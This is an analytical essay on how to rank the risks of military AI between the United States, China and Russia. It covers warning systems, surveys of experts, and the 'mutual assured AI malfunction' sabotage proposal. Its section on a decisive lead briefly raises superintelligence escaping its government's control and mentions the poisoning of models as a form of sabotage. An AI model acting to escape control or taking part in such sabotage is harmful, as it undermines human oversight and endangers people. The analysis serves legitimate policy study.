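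In the model, reliability and the choice of context affect how often crises begin. Transparency matters after an action and before the response, when the injured government has to work out the cause from what it saw.

Sisson offers three methods for deciding what to govern first. The most familiar is to multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, but she concedes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered crisis, or even of any broad type of crisis. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants, agrees, and says this is because there is too little data on real failures of military AI.

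This ignorance matters less for some comparisons than for others. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and the yearly chance that a faulty warning program starts one is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The expected toll is then between 100 and 100,000 deaths a year. If uncrewed boats caused between one and 20 collisions a year, with two deaths each, the direct toll would be between two and 40 deaths a year. The warning program ranks higher even though its probability is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. But a false alarm and a tracker that frightens a rival into striking could both lead to the same nuclear war. They would then be equally serious, and their ranking would depend entirely on probabilities that nobody knows.

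Another method is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis. This avoids estimating probabilities, but it omits scenarios nobody foresaw, and the count depends on how finely an analyst divides the possibilities. One analyst might count "collision at sea" as a single scenario, while another counts twenty, one for each disputed strait. Sun still finds the method useful for drawing attention to particular places, such as land borders and contested waters.

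The remaining method ranks systems by maturity, meaning how soon they will be ready for military use. Sun considers it perhaps the most practical of the three, but warns that an immature technology may advance suddenly. The method can also give high priority to nearly harmless systems, such as stock-control software, because they are very mature. Sun would govern the systems closest to deployment first and keep monitoring the rest.

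Colin Kahl, replying for the American side, doubts that agreement on priorities would be enough, because rivals can hardly tell which platforms use AI. He suggests "no-regrets" measures worth taking however the priorities are ranked. The two militaries could notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, agree on ways to authenticate crisis messages in case someone fakes a leader's voice, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. This approach is sensible, but officials would still have to choose among the measures if they could agree on only one or two.

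Sisson sees no basis for trusting one method more than another, and says her model is meant to be useful, not to prove or predict anything. She is also mainly concerned with harm to civilians, so an unlawful bombing campaign could rank very high by her standard even if it did not affect the nuclear balance.

### Asking how, when nobody knows how likely

A different approach is to examine how a technology could lead to war without estimating how likely that is. In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, Krause, Peh and Warren ask whether each technology changes the advantages that states have or think they have, how uncertain states are about each other, and how well they communicate. They apply these questions to hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and AI.

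AI's effects on stability differ between the two countries. Russia's progress is slow, but it has had some success with AI-enabled electronic warfare, which could help it disable satellites its enemies depend on in a war. Russian strategists also see AI as a way to produce convincing fakes, which would make any government's signals harder to believe. On the other hand, AI in air defences and early warning could help Russia protect its missiles. Russia would then be more confident that it could retaliate, which would make it less dangerous in a crisis.

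China raises concerns on all three questions. Chinese analysts fear that AI could undermine their country's ability to retaliate, Beijing is deliberately vague about what it means by "intelligentized" warfare, and faster automated decisions would leave less time to talk. But Krause and colleagues cannot say whether a sense of weakness would make Beijing more cautious, or whether it might make Beijing more reckless if it thought its missiles were at risk.

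The study leaves out the United States, whose tracking systems and missile defences the other two powers fear most. The questions also indicate the direction of an effect but not its size. Still, they suggest why some categories might matter more than others. Advantage depends mostly on where states use AI, while uncertainty and communication are closely related to transparency. Reliability, law and proliferation can bring two great powers to war only by affecting advantage, uncertainty or communication.

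### The argument for putting high-risk contexts first

The usual ranking places high-risk contexts first and transparency of doctrine second. Reliability moves up or down with the context, and proliferation and law come last. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Nuclear rivals are least likely to fight when each is sure it could retaliate after an attack, and each has roughly correct beliefs about the other.
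2. AI in high-risk contexts can weaken confidence in retaliation.
3. Secrecy about doctrine leads to false beliefs.
4. An unreliable system threatens stability in proportion to the danger of the context in which it works.
5. Unlawful use and proliferation lead to war between great powers only through longer chains of events.

The first premise is true of nuclear war but less so of smaller wars. India and Pakistan, for example, fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Correct beliefs also do not calm a government whose missiles are vulnerable to attack, so they help most when its ability to retaliate is already secure. That is a good reason to rank contexts above transparency.

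The best evidence for the second premise comes from a war game that Krause and colleagues describe. Teams whose nuclear command was vulnerable to cyberattack were willing to give up some safety and control, relying on automation and "dead hand" orders to strengthen their threat of retaliation. The players faced no real danger, but their behaviour fits the premise. SIPRI (2025) adds that AI can have such effects even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system. A disarming strike is still very difficult, so for now the premise depends more on what governments fear than on what AI can do.

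China would dispute the third premise. Krause and colleagues explain that Beijing considers ambiguity about its nuclear forces crucial to deterrence. A country with a smaller arsenal has good reason to hide its launchers. The premise is therefore wrong about where weapons are, though it still holds for the rules on using them.

Under the fourth premise, a program's yearly risk of causing war is the number of errors it makes in a year multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. If a supply program makes 1,000 errors a year, each with a one in 10 billion chance of leading to war, the yearly risk is one in 10 million. If a warning program makes one error every ten years, with a one in 1,000 chance of war each time, the yearly risk is one in 10,000, which is a thousand times higher even though the program makes one ten-thousandth as many errors.

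Because the two factors are multiplied, halving the warning program's errors would help as much as halving the chance that an error leads to war. Context comes first for the practical reason that a government can take the program out of the warning centre tomorrow, but no engineer can reduce its errors to zero. The two factors also affect each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make leaders more careful about where they use it. Conversely, leaders may use a better program in places where they would not have trusted the old one.

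One historical case counts against the fifth premise. In 1917 Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, which most neutral governments considered unlawful. This led fairly directly to war with another great power, as the United States declared war within about two months. Germany and the United States had other disputes, and there were no nuclear weapons to deter either of them, but the case is still a reason not to treat the law as irrelevant to peace.

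A long chain of events can cause more wars than a short one if it starts more often. If each step has an even chance of leading to the next, a chain of two steps ends in war 25 per cent of the time and a chain of five about 3 per cent. But the longer chain causes more wars if it starts ten times as often. Its main advantage is that governments have more opportunities to stop it.

The table compares the five categories. The steps are the events that would have to follow the AI problem before one great power attacked another. Another analyst might split or merge some of these steps.

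| Category | Route to war between great powers | Steps | Time to correct a mistake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk contexts | A leader believes a false warning, or strikes early for fear of losing missiles to a rival's tracker | 1 or 2 | Minutes for a warning, years for a tracker | Good for the mechanism, thin for AI itself |
| Transparency of doctrine | A government takes an accident for an order and retaliates | 2 or 3 | Hours or days | Good for crewed ships, thin for autonomous craft |
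| Safety and reliability | A fault causes harm, and what follows depends on the context | 2 to 5 | Seconds in air defence, months in logistics | Strong that faults kill, weak that they start wars |
| Proliferation | A third party or an ally uses a system, and one great power blames another | 3 or 4 | Years before the incident, hours after it | Attacks on nuclear forces have happened, but no great-power war has followed |
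| Compliance with law | Unlawful attacks draw in other states, until great powers are on opposite sides | 3 to 5 | Weeks or months | One strong case from 1917, nothing involving AI |

The usual ranking holds up fairly well when judged by steps and time. The evidence column supports it less, because it contains no case in which AI brought two great powers to war by any route.

### What experts fear most

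Surveys can show whether people who work on these problems have reached similar conclusions, though they cannot fill that gap. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026, 87 per cent of whom had served in the US government. Their top concern about military risks was that AI will speed up decisions beyond human command, and 54 per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. On nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than a deliberate attack, and 96 per cent said that a human must make any decision on nuclear use.

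Those answers favour high-risk contexts. But when asked about threats to American security in general, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among their top three. That concern is closer to proliferation. The same people can give different rankings in response to the two questions because an attack with a pathogen could be a disaster for the United States without bringing it into conflict with China.

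APLN, a network of senior figures in Asia-Pacific security, asked its members about emerging technologies and nuclear risk (APLN 2026). Cyber capabilities aimed at nuclear command worried 91 per cent of them, compared with 74 per cent for autonomous weapons and 70 per cent for AI in military decisions. The gap between cyber capabilities and AI in decisions was wider for "very negative" ratings, at 52 per cent and 26 per cent. In APLN's *Cyber attacks on command and control infrastructure greatest nuclear risk, expert survey* (2026), Joel Petersson Ivre, who ran the poll, suggests that members may see AI as a serious threat but not an urgent one.

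Only 46 people answered, so the gap between autonomous weapons and AI in decision-making is about two respondents. The options also overlap, because AI is becoming one of the best tools for cyberattack. Someone who ranked cyber threats first may have had AI in mind.

AI specialists are more divided. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose three main concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. None of the three surveys included a question about the five categories, or about which of them is most likely to cause a war between great powers.

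### AI that works

A serious objection to the usual ranking is that it encourages people to worry about the wrong kind of AI. A program that worked as intended and found every missile submarine could do more harm to stability than a drone that often crashed, yet most public discussion is about machines that fail.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) offer a thought experiment in OpenAI's *AI and International Security*. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level once expected at the end of its service life. Testing a sensor still takes ships and months at sea, which AI may not shorten much, and research on quieter submarines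 would presumably speed up too. But navies design submarines to serve for decades, so even a threefold acceleration could upset their plans.

High-risk contexts still rank first despite this objection, because the category's definition includes a rival's reaction to AI that works. But the objection changes what governments should do about them, because a promise to field only reliable AI would not reassure a state that hides its missiles. AI that works can also improve stability, as it would if it made Russia's forces easier to protect. The effect depends on whether the system makes its owner's ability to retaliate more secure or its rival's less secure.

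### Slow dangers and possible agreements

The ranking also gives more weight to dangers that could cause a war soon, so it may understate the risk from proliferation. Suppose high-risk contexts carry a steady 0.1 per cent chance of great-power war each year, while the chance from proliferation starts at 0.01 per cent and grows by 15 per cent a year as more groups and governments obtain capable systems. After 20 years, the cumulative chance of war would be about 2 per cent from high-risk contexts and 1 per cent from proliferation. After 40 years, it would be about 4 per cent from high-risk contexts and 16 per cent from proliferation.

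Those rates are invented, and 15 per cent growth for 40 years is a strong assumption. Defences could improve, and states attacked by an unmarked drone might learn to doubt that the first suspect is responsible. But the calculation shows that two people can rank the categories differently just because one is thinking about the next crisis and the other about the next generation. One practitioner in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey took the longer view, suggesting that the decisive competition may be over which models become the standard infrastructure for other countries' governments and armies.

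Another argument for ranking law higher is that governments already accept humanitarian law and have procedures for negotiating more of it, whereas no great power is offering to limit its tracking satellites. Diplomats' time may be better spent on a small danger that states can reduce than on a large one that nobody will negotiate about. Suppose an agreement on trackers would remove 50 units of danger but has a 1 per cent chance of success, while a rule that lost boats must switch themselves off would remove three units and has a 40 per cent chance. The expected reduction in danger is 0.5 units from the tracker agreement and 1.2 from the rule about boats.

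The case for law depends on law being easier to negotiate, and recent evidence on that is mixed. The Geneva talks produced a promise to draft something, while Trump and Xi agreed without a legal text that humans should be involved in military decisions. Some critics think any agreement would be a mistake. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that counting and capping weapons makes no sense for a general-purpose technology, and that China wants to slow everyone else down because it is behind. Such a motive would be a reason to examine Chinese proposals closely, but it does not explain why a rule against interfering with nuclear command would favour Beijing.

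Verification is the harder problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads of two Soviet missiles to tell them apart, since the missiles looked identical from outside and a treaty had banned only one of them. No instrument yet gives a comparable reading for an AI system, so rivals will probably first reach agreements they can check from a distance, such as some rules for encounters at sea, regardless of how much those agreements affect stability.

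### The race for a decisive lead

The five categories describe AI systems that armed forces use, so they leave out the fear that one country will build an AI so capable that the existing balance of forces no longer matters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could have this effect. A country that alone had it could use it to design missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and might become able to attack a nuclear power without fear of retaliation.

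Such a lead might come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could become one that no rival can close. Even a government with peaceful plans would frighten the others, because they could not rely on its promises and it might lose control of the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to stabilise this situation with "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which rivals sabotage a state's bid for dominance in AI before it succeeds. They expect states to threaten such sabotage anyway and want to turn the threats into a predictable system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Large data centres are hard to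 hide or bury, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that security at most AI laboratories is lax.

MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In Schelling's model, hidden submarines make a crisis more stable because neither side gains by striking first. MAIM requires AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable so that a first strike would work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say that MAIM resembles the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme more than nuclear retaliation. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

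Critics also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter states. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, examines the plan. Its objection, as Hendrycks and Khoja report it, is that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a government, and sabotage would do it five in damage beyond the loss of the project. If *s* is the chance of sabotage, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − *s*) − 5*s*, which is positive unless *s* exceeds about 95 per cent. If sabotage did a further 100 in damage, a 50 per cent chance of it would be enough to deter the government. But damage on that scale to a nuclear power's economy would look very much like the start of a war.

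Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop everyone. A government that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which slows it down, and its response to early warnings reveals how determined it is. This is reasonable, but it also means that MAIM could fail by making one side certain that the other is determined to dominate, while both are already attacking each other's computers.

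The plan depends on knowing how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's supporters acknowledge. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. A government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a commercial project, or wait until sabotage was pointless. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, which would leave time to act.

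*Against racing to AGI* warns that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat behind MAIM would rest on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Governments have strong reasons to improve security whatever they think of MAIM, because it also protects models from theft.

There may also be no decisive lead. Wildeford disputes the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney point out in a critique that the United States and China are probably only months apart. A country in the lead would also have to turn its AI's ideas into working weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with a wired jaw. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that today's gap is a poor guide to the gap after a recursion, but nobody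 can test that claim before one happens.

Other researchers at RAND prefer less threatening plans. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter an adversary's new capabilities. A state can build resilience without knowing who is ahead, but it would be little help against a rival that had found a way to escape retaliation.

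If a decisive lead is possible, it belongs beside high-risk contexts at the top of the ranking, because both threaten each side's confidence that it could retaliate. It does not fit that category as defined, since a company training a model is not performing a military task. A government could therefore keep AI out of its warning centres, publish its doctrine, obey the law and control its exports, and still alarm its rivals through the work of its private laboratories.

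### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow put first

The three governments would probably rank the categories differently. American policy gives the most weight to the risk of falling behind. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon to adopt the newest models faster and to rewrite Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Rivals who learned something about American doctrine from the old text will have to study the new one, and may wonder which safeguards will survive.

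Chinese experts worry about vulnerability. Krause and colleagues found that most Chinese commentators expect AI to erode strategic stability, and that China's armed forces see themselves as the weaker side. Xiao Qian, who also replied to Sisson, describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Xiao lists American technology controls among the causes. Sun wants the major powers to name military uses of AI that are off limits and to slow the arms race. Sun also doubts that states can separate their nuclear systems from their conventional ones. If they can't, the two sides will need better ways to interpret an attack on a system that serves both purposes.

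Russia's leaders think AI in early warning will make their arsenal less vulnerable, and they may use autonomous weapons to guard missile silos against saboteurs. Both uses could calm a crisis by securing Russia's ability to retaliate. But the leaders also see advantages in confusing their enemies with fakes, and the resulting false beliefs could make a crisis worse.

A ranking for each pair of rivals may also miss cooperation between two of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde that described a proposal to trade Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI technology. Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian drone has already benefited. This is ordinary military cooperation for Russia and China, but an American planner already worried about facing both at once may see two nuclear rivals improving their AI together.
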